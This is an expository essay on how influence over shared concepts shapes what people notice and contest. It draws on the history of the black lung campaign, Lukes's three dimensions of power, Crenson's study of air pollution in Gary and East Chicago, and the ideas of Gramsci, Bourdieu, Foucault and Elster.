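# How control over shared concepts affects what people can notice and contest

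## What does it mean to influence the concepts people use?

A concept is a way of grouping cases that carries expectations about what follows from belonging to the group. People use concepts to decide whether something that happens to them is bad luck, a normal part of life, or a wrong that somebody should put right. Philosophers and social scientists have therefore asked whether an actor who influences a population's concepts can, without force or threats, reduce what its members notice and challenge. The political theorist Steven Lukes calls this kind of power the third dimension of power. The question also applies to AI systems, which many people now use to write, look things up and talk over their problems.

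Coal miners' lung disease in the United States is a useful first case because its name changed during a political fight and many of the people involved left accounts of it.

### From "miners' asthma" to "black lung"

Breathing coal dust for years damages the lungs. *Coal Workers' Lung Diseases*, by Wagner, Attfield and Merchant, traces the first documented cases to Scotland in 1836. In the American coalfields, people called the condition "miners' asthma". Mainstream medical opinion there considered it a normal condition of mine work and no serious problem, according to *Black Lung Movement*, an entry in e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia. *Too Sick to Work, Too Young to Die* (Southern Exposure, 1984), a collection of interviews with participants, recounts that physicians blamed the worst symptoms on drink, dislike of hard work or "fear of the mines". Most coal states did not recognise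 the disease in their compensation laws, so most sick miners received no compensation.

In the autumn of 1968, a few union activists in southern West Virginia began holding meetings about "black lung". Ten or twelve people came to the first one. Three sympathetic doctors, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, spoke at rallies, where the audience could handle a dead miner's lungs. The activists founded a Black Lung Association, hired a lawyer to draft a bill, and in February 1969 went on strike without their union's approval. The strike began with 282 men at one mine and, by e-WV's account, grew to include all of the state's 40,000 or more miners. The state legislature passed a compensation law in March. At the end of the year, Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which limited the dust in mine air and paid federal compensation to disabled miners and to widows. The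 sociologist Barbara Ellen Smith, a former worker for the association, estimates in *Digging Our Own Graves* (2020) that about half a million people have since received payments, though she acknowledges that the figure is an extrapolation.

The new name plausibly helped the campaign, because "black lung" points to the coal, whereas "asthma" suggests a complaint that anybody might have. Southern Exposure notes that the phrase meant little to most Americans before the campaign and afterwards served as shorthand for a national issue. It also united people with different aims. Gibbs Kinderman, an organiser whose real target was the union's leadership, recalled that black lung was something everybody could agree on.

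But miners did not need the name to know that they were ill. Clara Cody, whose father, husband and brother all had bad lungs, said that she had known of the problem all her life and that everyone else had too. The union had also protested under the old name. It publicised "miners' asthma" at federal hearings in 1902–3 and began to press for compensation in 1915 (Alan Derickson, *The United Mine Workers of America and the recognition of occupational respiratory diseases*). Delegates to its conventions repeatedly asked for compensation from 1942 to 1968, but an authoritarian leadership ignored or sidetracked them.

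Much else changed around 1968. Mechanised mining had raised dust levels, and the miners who had breathed the dust were reaching retirement. In November an explosion at Farmington killed 78 miners, and a television audience heard officials defend the company. *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, a page by the federal mine safety agency (MSHA), calls the explosion a flashpoint for reform. *Nuisance dust* (2013), a history of the dust limits, concludes that reform depended critically on new scientific findings and a movement in the coalfields. No coalfield ran the same campaign under the old name, so nobody can say how much the new name contributed. It was at most one cause among several, and participants harshly criticised what the strike won in West Virginia. One speaker at the final rally told the miners that they had won a great victory, then told a colleague that the bill was worthless.

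### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives a more exact account of how an injury turns into a conflict. It starts with an "unperceived injurious experience", a harm that the person has not registered as one. For example, some people living downwind of a nuclear test site might have cancer without knowing it. In naming, a person says to herself that an experience has injured her. In blaming, she attributes the injury to somebody's fault and believes that something might be done about it, however unlikely a remedy may be. In claiming, she asks the party she holds responsible for redress. If that party refuses, offers less than she asked or delays, there is a dispute.

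Most injuries never get that far, and Felstiner and colleagues hold that most of those that drop out do so early in the sequence. They suggest that naming may be the critical step, so that the amount of conflict in a society depends more on what people perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later. In an example close to the miners' case, shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

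People can "name" an injury in this sense without having a word for it. By Cody's account, miners and their families had already named the injury to themselves, and the obstacles came afterwards. The doctors' talk of drink and fear put the blame on the miner, and people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain of it. The law then stopped many of those who did complain. In Derickson's oral history *Lorin Kerr* (1990), a physician with the union's health fund recalls that the fund brought over British specialists in the 1950s to teach coalfield doctors the correct diagnosis. More miners filed claims as a result, but it did them little good because the law recognised only silicosis, the disease caused by silica dust.

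Felstiner and colleagues admit that naming is hard to study directly. To find out which shipyard workers are sick without knowing it, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and her questions may make the workers aware of them. She can sometimes avoid this problem by using aggregate figures. Suppose that 30 per cent of an exposed population will develop cancer, and that only 10 per cent know they are ill. She can compare the schooling of that 10 per cent with everybody else's to learn whether education helps people to notice, provided that schooling has no connection with the cancer itself. This method needs an independent count of the injured, which medicine can supply for tumours but which may not exist for slights or unfair wages. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary on this line of research, adds that the three stages are indistinct in practice and that many unperceived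 injuries will never be recorded. Anyone who asserts that a whole population has failed to notice a wrong faces the same difficulty.

### Words, concepts, frames and beliefs

A word is a label for a concept, and either can change without the other. When people regard a fifty-year-old miner's breathlessness as an ordinary condition of mine work, they expect to see it in a coal town and draw no further conclusions. Regarding it as an occupational disease implies that something at his workplace caused it, that somebody could perhaps have prevented it, and that somebody may owe him money. In 1902–3 the union used the old word for this second concept.

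People can also share a word but draw its boundary in different places. Smith describes five decades of struggle between miners and physicians over what black lung is. Under the restrictive medical definition, it is coal workers' pneumoconiosis, a single disease that shows on X-rays and seldom disables anyone. Miners and their families used the term for the whole range of disabling lung illness caused by working in a mine. A miner with failing lungs and a clear X-ray has black lung only under the miners' definition, so his compensation depends on which definition the authorities adopt. The broader definition has become more accepted. *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners*, which uses surveillance records up to 2024, counts silicosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as black lung. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation,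 reports that each expansion of the definition came only after a long fight.

A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Coal operators drew attention to the politics of the compensation bill by calling it "galloping socialism". Woodrow Mullins, one of the association's founders, drew attention to the deaths by standing a casket in the state capitol. Either frame could change a legislator's attitude to the bill, which researchers call a framing effect, without changing his concept of the disease.

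Beliefs are different again, because evidence can show them to be false. Buff suggested that as many as half of West Virginia's miners had black lung, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *March 14, 1974*. The operators blamed the miners' lung disease on smoking and pollution rather than coal dust. Each side could understand the other and still think it mistaken.

Still, the concepts people have affect which beliefs they can form and how they interpret evidence. In another of Derickson's interviews, *Donald L. Rasmussen* (1991), the doctor remembers showing a professor a soft-coal miner's grossly abnormal X-rays when he was a medical student. The professor replied that either Rasmussen had taken a poor history or the patient was a liar, because soft-coal miners do not get silicosis. Silicosis may have been the wrong diagnosis, but the professor seems to have had no other category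 for a miner's scarred lungs, so he doubted the patient instead.

### Coercion, censorship, lying and argument

Miners kept quiet for many reasons unrelated to their concepts, including coercion. Men at the association's founding meeting expected the company to fire them, and other miners stayed away from the early meetings because they feared their own union. A threat makes it riskier to act on a grievance but can leave the grievance itself unchanged.

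Censorship keeps facts from people who already have the concepts to use them. Rasmussen told Derickson that those running the federal survey of miners' lungs in the 1960s refused to give the men their own results, despite hundreds of requests. Lying gives people a false belief. Cody described company doctors who did much the same thing by diagnosing silicosis and withholding the news until the three-year limit for a claim had run out. A physician who sincerely regarded breathlessness as normal in a miner instead passed on a way of classifying the illness under which there was nothing to report. Both kinds of doctor left the patient equally reassured, so it is hard to tell the cases apart afterwards. Bill Bailey, a miner's son, thought that many doctors recognized the disease but were afraid to name it because the coal companies sent them business.

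Buff and his colleagues were influencing concepts too. They did it in public, with reasons and specimens, and the operators could and did answer them. Influence over concepts therefore includes much of teaching, science and campaigning, and it need not be hidden or hostile. It also overlaps with the other methods, since an actor who suppresses a study may keep a whole category of illness out of use. One way to separate them is to ask what a silent person would need before she objected. She might need protection from reprisal, a fact that someone has kept from her, or the correction of a falsehood. If she has all of these and still needs a different way of classifying what she already knows, her concepts are keeping her from objecting.

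### The five links

The claim that someone holds power over a population through its concepts is really several claims about cause and effect. For such control to reduce people's ability to challenge their arrangements, five links must all hold:

- Supply: an actor affects which concepts are on offer.
- Uptake: people adopt those concepts in their own speech and thought.
- Recognition: the adopted concepts change what people notice or judge to be wrong.
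- Contest: the change in recognition changes what people challenge.
- Persistence: the effect survives time and rival sources.

A concept can be introduced without being adopted, adopted without changing what people notice, and change what they notice without leading them to contest it, so each step needs its own evidence. The history of black lung includes failures at nearly every step. A British medical committee introduced the term "coal workers' pneumoconiosis" in 1942, as Wagner and colleagues report. Around 1959 Rasmussen attended a hospital conference in Denver on a patient with the disease, and only one doctor there knew anything about it. The concept had been available for about seventeen years with little uptake. People may also adopt a word without perceiving anything differently. Joe Malay, an early leader of the movement, said that the first miners to walk out in 1969 had struck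 over some other grievance, and perhaps called it black lung to avoid losing their jobs. Cody's neighbours recognised the illness for decades without a mass movement against it.

If only some people take each step from adopting a concept to acting on it, its influence shrinks along the way. For example, if half of a population adopts a new concept, half of the adopters judge something differently because of it, and half of those change what they challenge, the concept has altered the conduct of one person in eight.

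In this case, a concept spread while protest grew, whereas the worry about power is that a powerful actor can reduce protest by withholding or replacing a concept. That is a separate claim, and the decades when the term "miners' asthma" was in use support it only weakly, because miners often complained under that name.

The name "black lung" has lasted better than the gains that came with it. Southern Exposure reports that by 1984 officials were approving about 3 per cent of initial claims. In the early 1970s the disease affected around a third of long-term underground miners. According to *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016), rates plunged after the dust limits took effect but later rose steeply again. Miners in southern West Virginia still use the name, but they now work without a union, which Smith considers one reason the disease has come back.

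## How can power work where there is no open conflict?

In 1969, miners and coal operators fought publicly over West Virginia's compensation bill, and an observer could begin to judge who held power by seeing who got their way. In the decades before, there was much less open conflict to observe. From the 1950s to the 1970s, political scientists and sociologists debated whether power can be at work in such quiet periods, and the idea of a third dimension of power came out of that debate.

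### Who wins open decisions

The dispute began over American democracy. In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite dominated the United States, and Floyd Hunter argued much the same about a city of half a million people, where he found that the top leaders mostly agreed and ordinary residents had no voice in policy. Robert Dahl replied in 1958 that neither had tested the claim against specific decisions. According to Lukes's *Power* (2005), Dahl proposed a test in which the investigator has to identify the supposed elite as a definite group and collect a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences run counter to those of other groups. Under this test, the group is a ruling elite if it regularly prevails in those decisions.

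Dahl defined power as follows. A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he applied this definition to New Haven, Connecticut, by studying decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each decision, he recorded whose proposals succeeded, whose failed, and who vetoed someone else's. He considered the participants with the highest proportion of successes the most influential.

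Dahl found that different people prevailed in different areas and that no single group dominated all three. Voters also had indirect influence over elected politicians, who kept the next election in mind. He concluded that nearly any dissatisfied group could find someone in politics to speak for it. Scholars use the term pluralism for this view that power is dispersed.

The method relies on records and behaviour that other researchers can check, and, as Lukes acknowledges, it could have revealed an elite if New Haven had had one. But it counts only disagreements that reach the point of decision, and it treats people's interests as identical to the policies they openly favour. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, defended this restriction by arguing that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst.

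### Keeping issues off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power has a second face. A also exercises power over B by strengthening the values, customs or procedures that confine public debate to matters harmless to A. If A succeeds, B cannot raise the issues that would hurt A, so a sample of decisions like Dahl's will not include them. Bachrach and Baratz used the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the way any organisation gives some conflicts an outlet and suppresses others.

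They called the means of suppression a nondecision, which they defined as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can stifle a demand before anyone voices it or keep the demand from reaching the body that could act on it. If that fails, officials can still ruin the resulting policy when they carry it out. The leaders of the miners' union did something of this kind when they sidetracked their delegates' requests for compensation. Someone who studied only the questions those leaders put to a decision could have concluded that the members cared little about lung disease.

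Bachrach and Baratz applied the idea to poverty and race in Baltimore. The mayor and business leaders deflected Black residents' demands by making certain appointments, setting up task forces and supporting some welfare measures. Black residents eventually gained access to the city's politics through an open struggle that included riots. Lukes considers the study thin because it deals only with particular decisions by particular people. He would also have wanted to know how leaders' inactivity and the weight of the city's institutions had for so long kept Black residents from even trying to take part.

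Bachrach and Baratz required evidence of a grievance, even if it was covert, meaning that people held it but had never had a public hearing for it. If a researcher found no conflict, open or covert, they wrote, she had to presume that people agreed with the existing arrangements. They accepted that such agreement might be false, but they thought no political analyst could establish this and suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. They had adopted the requirement under pressure from pluralist critics, who asked how anybody could verify an event that did not happen. The requirement gives researchers something to look for, but it excludes anyone who has not yet formed a complaint.

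### Preventing a grievance from forming

Lukes took up that excluded case in 1974. He argued that Dahl's side and its critics both wrongly supposed that power requires conflict, because they could detect it only in conflict. But A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants. This may be the most effective method, since B then has nothing to resist. People may accept their position because they cannot imagine another, see it as natural and unchangeable, or value it as beneficial or ordained by God. An analyst who treats the absence of complaint as proof of agreement rules out these possibilities by definition.

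The earlier writers had themselves supplied some of the evidence for this. Dahl described how the patricians who ran New Haven in the early nineteenth century governed people who also believed in the patricians' right to govern, and he remarked that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them. Bachrach and Baratz counted manipulation as a type of power. In manipulation, B complies with A's demand without recognising where it comes from or exactly what it is, so she can hardly be in open conflict with A over it.

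Lukes also thought that both sides paid too much attention to individual choices. A system can favour some people over others through routine and custom, without anybody deciding that it should. He called Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view. He offered a third view, which also covers the kinds of power that can be identified using the other two.

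In a later encyclopedia article, he explains the third view by way of three assumptions that it rejects:

- Power consists of positive, intended actions. Against this, people may censor themselves because they expect a reaction, while the powerful do nothing.
- Power requires conflict. Sometimes its most effective form is the capacity to prevent conflict from arising.
- People's own preferences are a safe guide to their interests. He holds that power can deflect people from understanding their interests and so from pursuing them, and he describes this as the most contested part of his view.

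### What an analyst has to show

Under the 1974 definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Anyone who applies this definition where there is no open conflict must prove two things.

One is to show that the outcome conflicts with B's interests. B has not complained, so the analyst cannot rely on B's stated preferences. Lukes appeals instead to B's real interests, meaning what B would choose with relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. If A's interests contradict B's real interests, there is a latent conflict, even if neither ever notices it.

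The analyst also has to show causation, which means giving grounds for thinking that B would have thought or acted differently if not for A, and identifying the mechanism by which A prevented it. In an open conflict, such as when miners demand a law and the operators defeat it, nobody needs to speculate about what the miners would have done otherwise. Lukes thinks that indirect evidence can fill this gap when there is no open conflict, though never conclusively. He suggests looking at how people behave when an apparatus of control relaxes, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or at how they respond when they see a chance to leave a subordinate position.

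Several causes may also work together. Suppose a town's employer and its church each have enough influence to keep people quiet. If either influence stopped, the other would still keep them quiet. Lukes counts both as exercising power in what he calls the operative sense, and reserves the effective sense for an actor who does alter the result. So if one influence disappears and people stay quiet, a researcher cannot conclude that the actor behind it had no power. The same difficulty arises with a miner who fears losing his job and also regards his breathlessness as normal. He may stay silent if only the fear is removed or only his idea of what is normal changes.

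Under this definition, A can exercise power without intending the effect or even knowing about it. But Lukes requires that A could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences, because attributing power to someone means holding them responsible. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists do not know of the danger, since they could have investigated. Cigarette companies exercised no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, whether a coalfield doctor exercised power when he told a miner that breathlessness was normal depends largely on the date. By 1960 he could have learned better, because the British diagnosis was available. The requirement also excludes outcomes that no person or organisation could have changed. Lukes attributes these to social structure, which may also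 account for many of the concepts people inherit.

Lukes is less sure whether persuasion by good reasons is power. A speaker who convinces a listener has caused her to think differently, yet she has accepted the reasons for herself. Lukes is inclined to answer both yes and no, and he sees no way to resolve the contradiction. But his definition of power also requires acting against the other person's interests. The doctors who campaigned about black lung changed how miners classified their illness, but as far as anyone can tell, they did not act against the miners' interests and so did not exercise power over them in Lukes's sense.

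### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main example of how to meet these requirements comes from the political scientist Matthew Crenson. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why some American cities took up dirty air as a political issue much later than others, or less effectively. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

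U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its air pollution ordinance, no strong party organisation. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for many years, largely through its reputation. People expected the company to react badly, so they did not press the matter, although it had made no threats and seldom intervened in the city's discussions. The issue finally emerged in large part because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, according to Crenson, the company influenced the content of Gary's ordinance without taking any action on it.

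Crenson then compared 51 cities, using interviews with political leaders. Pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Part of his explanation was that the cost of cleaner air falls heavily on a few firms, which have good reason to resist, while the benefit is spread so thinly that few people will fight for it. Party leaders who trade in specific favours also gain little from cleaner air. Cities preoccupied with industrial growth tended to ignore air pollution, because concern about one issue could crowd out another.

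The comparison gives some support to the claim about what would have happened otherwise. If East Chicago shows what Gary would have been like without a single dominant employer, the employer's presence delayed cleaner air for Gary's residents by up to thirteen years. But the cities may have differed in other relevant ways, and they did differ in their party organisation. Crenson's larger survey gives a little evidence on how that difference mattered. A strong party usually hurt the issue's chances but improved them where industry had a reputation for power, because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's support. If the same was true of Gary, its party should have helped the campaign for clean air, which makes the company's reputation the likelier cause of the delay.

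Lukes judges that Crenson met both parts of the causal requirement. People would rather not be poisoned, so it is reasonable to expect that Gary's residents would have wanted cleaner air, and Crenson documented how the company prevented them from getting it. But Lukes adds the condition that controlling pollution would not have put people out of work. If residents believed that it would, they may have kept quiet because they had weighed their health against their wages. Crenson himself did not claim to measure real interests.

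Even if the condition holds, the case looks more like agenda control than the shaping of beliefs. Gary's anti-pollution campaigners knew exactly what they objected to and said so, but they had no opponent who would answer them in public. One of them recalled that the company's executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought the campaign might have achieved something if there had been a fight.

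Crenson's mechanism fits this reading, because a councillor who expects a powerful company to retaliate learns that acting on pollution is risky but need not change his opinion of the smoke. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) gives an example from the nearby Hammond–Whiting area, where a metal smelter was causing complaints. Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control, said in 1969 that a company sometimes needed only to telephone a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move, and the rules would go unenforced. Weigand plainly understood the pollution and worked hard against it, but the hint about moving deterred the people he depended on.

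Crenson went further in places, suggesting that political institutions can influence what people care about and stunt a public's political awareness, so Lukes places the book on the borderline between the second and third views of power. But Crenson's evidence concerns which issues surfaced in politics, and his interviews were with leaders. This evidence can't distinguish residents who had stopped minding the smoke from those who minded but saw no point in saying so. A researcher would have had to ask residents of Gary and East Chicago what they thought of the air before either city passed its law. If Gary's residents had objected less than people breathing the same air in East Chicago, and she could trace the difference to the company, she would have had a case of power as the third view describes it. As it stands, the study supports the link from recognition to contest: a powerful actor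 can stop people from challenging what they already recognise as wrong.

### Power as a capacity

In the second edition, thirty years later, Lukes calls his original definition a mistake because it equated power with its exercise. He now treats power as a capacity that its holder may never need to use. This view fits Gary better, since U.S. Steel's power lay mostly in what people believed it could do. Lukes also says it is wrong to equate power with the resources behind it. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam but could not turn it into control.

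He defines power more widely as the ability to bring about significant effects, by advancing one's own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse. Its extent depends on how many issues it covers and how well it holds up when circumstances change. The effects can be unintended, and power is greater if its holder can get results without acting.

On this account, power over other people need not harm them. A teacher or therapist may use power over somebody to make that person more capable and independent. Domination is power that works against the people subject to it. Following the philosopher Spinoza, Lukes describes it as constraining people's choices and so preventing them from living as their own nature and judgement dictate. His 1974 definition of power required that B's interests suffer, a condition he now applies only to domination.

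This change separates two questions that the old definition treated as one. An actor has power over people if it can change how they classify their experience. Whether it dominates them depends on how the new classification affects their interests and their ability to judge for themselves. For example, a school that teaches children to recognise bullying exercises power over their concepts, but most people would say that this does the children good.

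Lukes also admits that he had written as if each person had a single interest. People have many, and these can conflict. A steelworker in Gary had an interest in both clean air and his job, and a policy could serve one and harm the other. The word "interest" can mean what a person prefers, what anybody needs for a decent life (such as health and shelter) whether or not they want it, or what makes a particular life go well as a whole. An analyst who says that a silent population is acting against its interests has to say which interests she means and why they outweigh the rest. Lukes accepts that this involves a value judgement, and that people who agree on all the facts may therefore still disagree about who has power.

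The third edition of Lukes's *Power*, published in 2021, keeps the earlier texts and adds two chapters that develop the theory and present empirical cases.

### Desires, beliefs and concepts

In 1974, Lukes wrote that power can shape people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences". The phrase covers at least three effects, which would look alike from outside. Imagine three residents of a steel town who never complain about the air. The first knows that the smoke is harmful but has come to want steady wages and a quiet life more than clean air. The second would object if he thought the smoke was harmful, but he believes an assurance that it is safe. The third thinks of the smoke as part of the local climate, like the wind off the lake. It has not occurred to her that smoke is something a company does to people, so she never asks whether the company may do it. If somebody brought about each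 of these states, power has worked on a desire in the first resident, a belief in the second and a concept in the third.

Lukes says most about desires and beliefs. His original argument is about getting people to want what the powerful want them to want. In the second edition he describes people who acquire beliefs and desires that lead them to consent or adapt to being dominated. Concepts seem to be the least developed of the three. He comes close to discussing them when he lists ways people accept their position, since someone who cannot imagine an alternative may lack the concept of one. He quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly, who gives "the sheer unavailability of alternative ideological frames" as one possible reason why subordinate groups do not rebel. He also discusses dominant groups that control the means of interpretation, treat their own experience as the norm and use stereotypes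 to mark other people out. These remarks all bear on how people classify things, but he does not work out how a missing or altered concept differs from a false belief.

The difference matters because he says the third dimension of power works by misleading people and so distorting their judgement. That describes the second resident well, but it fits the third resident less well because she may hold no false belief, since smoke is as regular in her town as the wind.

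The difference also affects how far anyone can test the claim. A researcher can test the first resident's desire by offering her a real choice between cleaner air and something else she values, and the second resident's belief by showing him measurements. To find out whether the third would object under a different concept, the researcher has to explain the concept, and the explanation may create the objection. Felstiner and colleagues met this difficulty in studying naming. One way around it is to compare similar groups that learned a concept at different times, much as Crenson compared two cities that acted thirteen years apart. The researcher would have to record what people in each group noticed and judged to be wrong, as well as which issues reached the city council.

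## How do other theories explain why people accept arrangements that harm them?

Lukes attributes power only to someone who could have acted differently. But perhaps nobody decided that a resident of a steel town should think of smoke as part of the climate. Her parents may have talked that way, like everybody else they knew. Other writers have tried to explain why people accept harmful arrangements, and most of their explanations do not require anyone to be at fault. These writers disagree about whether people do so because of their ideas, habits, sense of who they are, wants or need to cooperate with others. Each explanation requires different evidence and suggests a different remedy.

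### Consent and borrowed ideas

Antonio Gramsci led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. He wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia but not in western Europe, even during severe economic crises. His answer was hegemony, meaning rule through leadership and consent, with force in reserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he thought modern states build this consent through schools, churches, newspapers and private associations. A ruling class may also give up some of its immediate interests to keep other groups' support. People who instruct or direct others do much of this work, and Gramsci counts managers and technicians among them as well as priests and philosophers.

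People who consent in this sense may not fully agree. Gramsci, in *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, describes a worker with two conceptions of the world. One is implicit in what he does and unites him with his fellow workers. The other is the one he puts into words, which he inherited from the past and accepted uncritically. For example, a mill hand might say that the owner deserves the profits because he takes the risks, yet go on strike, confident that the mill cannot run without its workers. Gramsci calls this a contradictory consciousness and thinks it can leave people unable to decide or act. He doubts that self-deception explains it when whole populations are involved. In his view, a subordinate group borrows its stated ideas from another group and believes them in normal times, and its own conception appears only briefly, when its members act together.

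People pick up the borrowed ideas partly through language. Gramsci (1932), in *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism*, describes language as a totality of notions and concepts, so a child who learns to talk also learns a view of the world. He calls the everyday part of this view common sense, a disjointed mixture that includes religion and folklore. Some of it is sound. For instance, being "philosophical" about a misfortune means resigning oneself to it, but also reflecting instead of acting on impulse. Gramsci wanted political educators to build on the second meaning rather than dismiss the whole phrase.

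Gramsci's account allows for deliberate influence but does not require it. He says that the Catholic Church disciplined its intellectuals to keep them from drifting too far from ordinary believers. Yet much of common sense is left over from older philosophies that nobody now promotes.

Gramsci's account would be wrong about people who had held critical views all along and repeated the official ones for safety, as the political scientist James Scott argues many subordinate groups do. It would also be weakened if people showed no more independence when they acted together than when they talked. An observer who sympathises with strikers can attribute every strike to the workers' own conception and every return to work to the borrowed one, so she needs to say beforehand which actions would count against her interpretation. Clara Cody's recollection that everyone in the coalfield knew about the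 lung disease fits the account poorly, because her neighbours seem to have had few borrowed opinions about it.

### What goes without saying

Gramsci's worker can state the ideas he has borrowed, but the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was more interested in what people never think to state. He called this doxa, meaning assumptions that fit a way of life so well that nobody recognises them as assumptions. Children acquire them largely by watching where people sit, who speaks first and which jobs the girls do. Bourdieu called the resulting dispositions the habitus. People then judge their society using habits that the same society gave them, so its arrangements look natural. Deer's *Doxa* treats the concept as crucial to how the habitus relates to the structure of a field, which is Bourdieu's word for a sphere of life with its own rules and stakes.

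Doxa ends when somebody voices an alternative. Bourdieu called the dissenting opinion heterodoxy and the defence of the old arrangement orthodoxy. The defenders want to make the arrangement unquestioned again, but they cannot fully succeed, because arguing for it concedes that someone might reject it. Public defence of an arrangement is therefore a sign that it is no longer doxa. Coal operators were defending an orthodoxy when they publicly blamed smoking and pollution for miners' lung disease. A doctor who wrote nothing in a miner's notes, because shortness of breath seemed normal for miners, was acting on doxa.

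Bourdieu also wrote about symbolic power, the capacity to make people see the social world in a certain way because they accept the speaker's authority. In *Doxa y vida ordinaria*, he and the critic Terry Eagleton discuss his idea that language is at least as much an instrument of power as of communication. His main example is schools, which teach one variety of a language as correct and treat the others as mistakes. Pupils who speak a dialect often come to share this judgement without ever mastering the correct form, so they apologise for how they talk or keep quiet in front of officials. In 1974 the mayor of Pau, in south-western France, gave a speech in Béarnais, the regional language, and a newspaper reported that the audience was greatly moved. Bourdieu observed that Béarnais speakers could find this touching only if they already accepted French as the proper language for such an occasion.

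Officials can also decide what a category means. The long argument over how to define black lung was partly about who had the standing to make a definition official. In Bourdieu's account, this power does not depend on bad intentions. A teacher who corrects a child's grammar, for example, usually means to help.

Dialect speakers who think well of their own speech despite their schooling would be one kind of evidence against Bourdieu. The linguist Peter Trudgill found some in Norwich, where many men claimed to use less standard pronunciations than his recordings showed. Schooling had evidently not convinced them completely that standard speech was better, though they might still have changed their accent in front of a magistrate. The evidence against a claim of doxa would be people who can, without prompting, describe an alternative and explain why they put up with the present arrangement.

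### Categories that help to form people

The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that classifications help shape the people they describe. Experts divide people into normal and abnormal, institutions treat them accordingly, and people learn the category and start monitoring themselves against it. He illustrated this with a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is.

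In *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault's main example of a new kind of person is the homosexual. Older laws had forbidden certain acts, which anyone might commit. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists instead described a type of person, with a characteristic childhood and temperament, whose acts showed what he was. Doctors and courts began to treat men as members of this type, and some men came to understand their own lives that way.

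Foucault noted that the people condemned by the category began to defend homosexuality as natural, often in the doctors' vocabulary. In the United States, gay activists later disrupted psychiatrists' meetings, and the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973. A concept can therefore lower people's standing and also give them a basis for organising, so an actor who controls which concepts are available may not control how people use them.

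Individual psychiatrists had their own aims, but on Foucault's account nobody planned the overall result. His account creates a difficulty for Lukes, who identifies a person's real interests by asking what she would choose independently of the power over her. If that power helped to form her, there may be no independent self to ask about. The philosopher Sally Haslanger raises a similar problem in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (2020), where she describes two interests she has as a person shaped by society. As a white woman, she has an interest in occupying that position fluently, because failing to do so would disadvantage her. She also has an interest in overturning the system that makes the position matter.

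Foucault's claim would be weaker if people had understood themselves in the same way before the category existed. The historian Rictor Norton argues that some did. In the "molly houses" of eighteenth-century London, men met for company and sex, gave each other women's names, and seem to have regarded themselves as a distinct sort of people. If Norton is right, the psychiatrists partly renamed an existing group, though they could still have changed how others treated its members and how those members explained themselves.

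### Wanting only what seems possible

The social theorist Jon Elster explains acceptance by changes in what people want. He uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People with adaptive preferences have stopped wanting something because they cannot have it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that in Elster's account this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of a desire one cannot fulfil. This differs from deliberately deciding to want less, as an injured runner might when she takes up swimming. Adaptive preferences are also a problem for measuring welfare by whether people get what they want, because by that measure people lose nothing when they are denied something they no longer want.

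Martha Nussbaum extends the idea to people who never wanted something because they had grown up without it. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) discusses women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished, had no reliable clean water, and apparently did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme worked with them, they began to press local officials for clean water and electricity. One would expect this kind of change if a missing concept had kept them quiet. But the programme also brought the women together and probably gave them reason to think officials might listen. Since there was no comparison group, nobody can say how much coming to see their conditions as unhealthy contributed to the change.

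Concepts matter less in Elster's version, since the fox already understands what grapes are. Neither version requires anyone to intend the result. Elster argues that oppressed people can come to justify their own oppression without help, and that their rulers may benefit from this without having caused it. This is a serious objection to inferring the third dimension of power from the fact that an employer benefits from a population's resignation.

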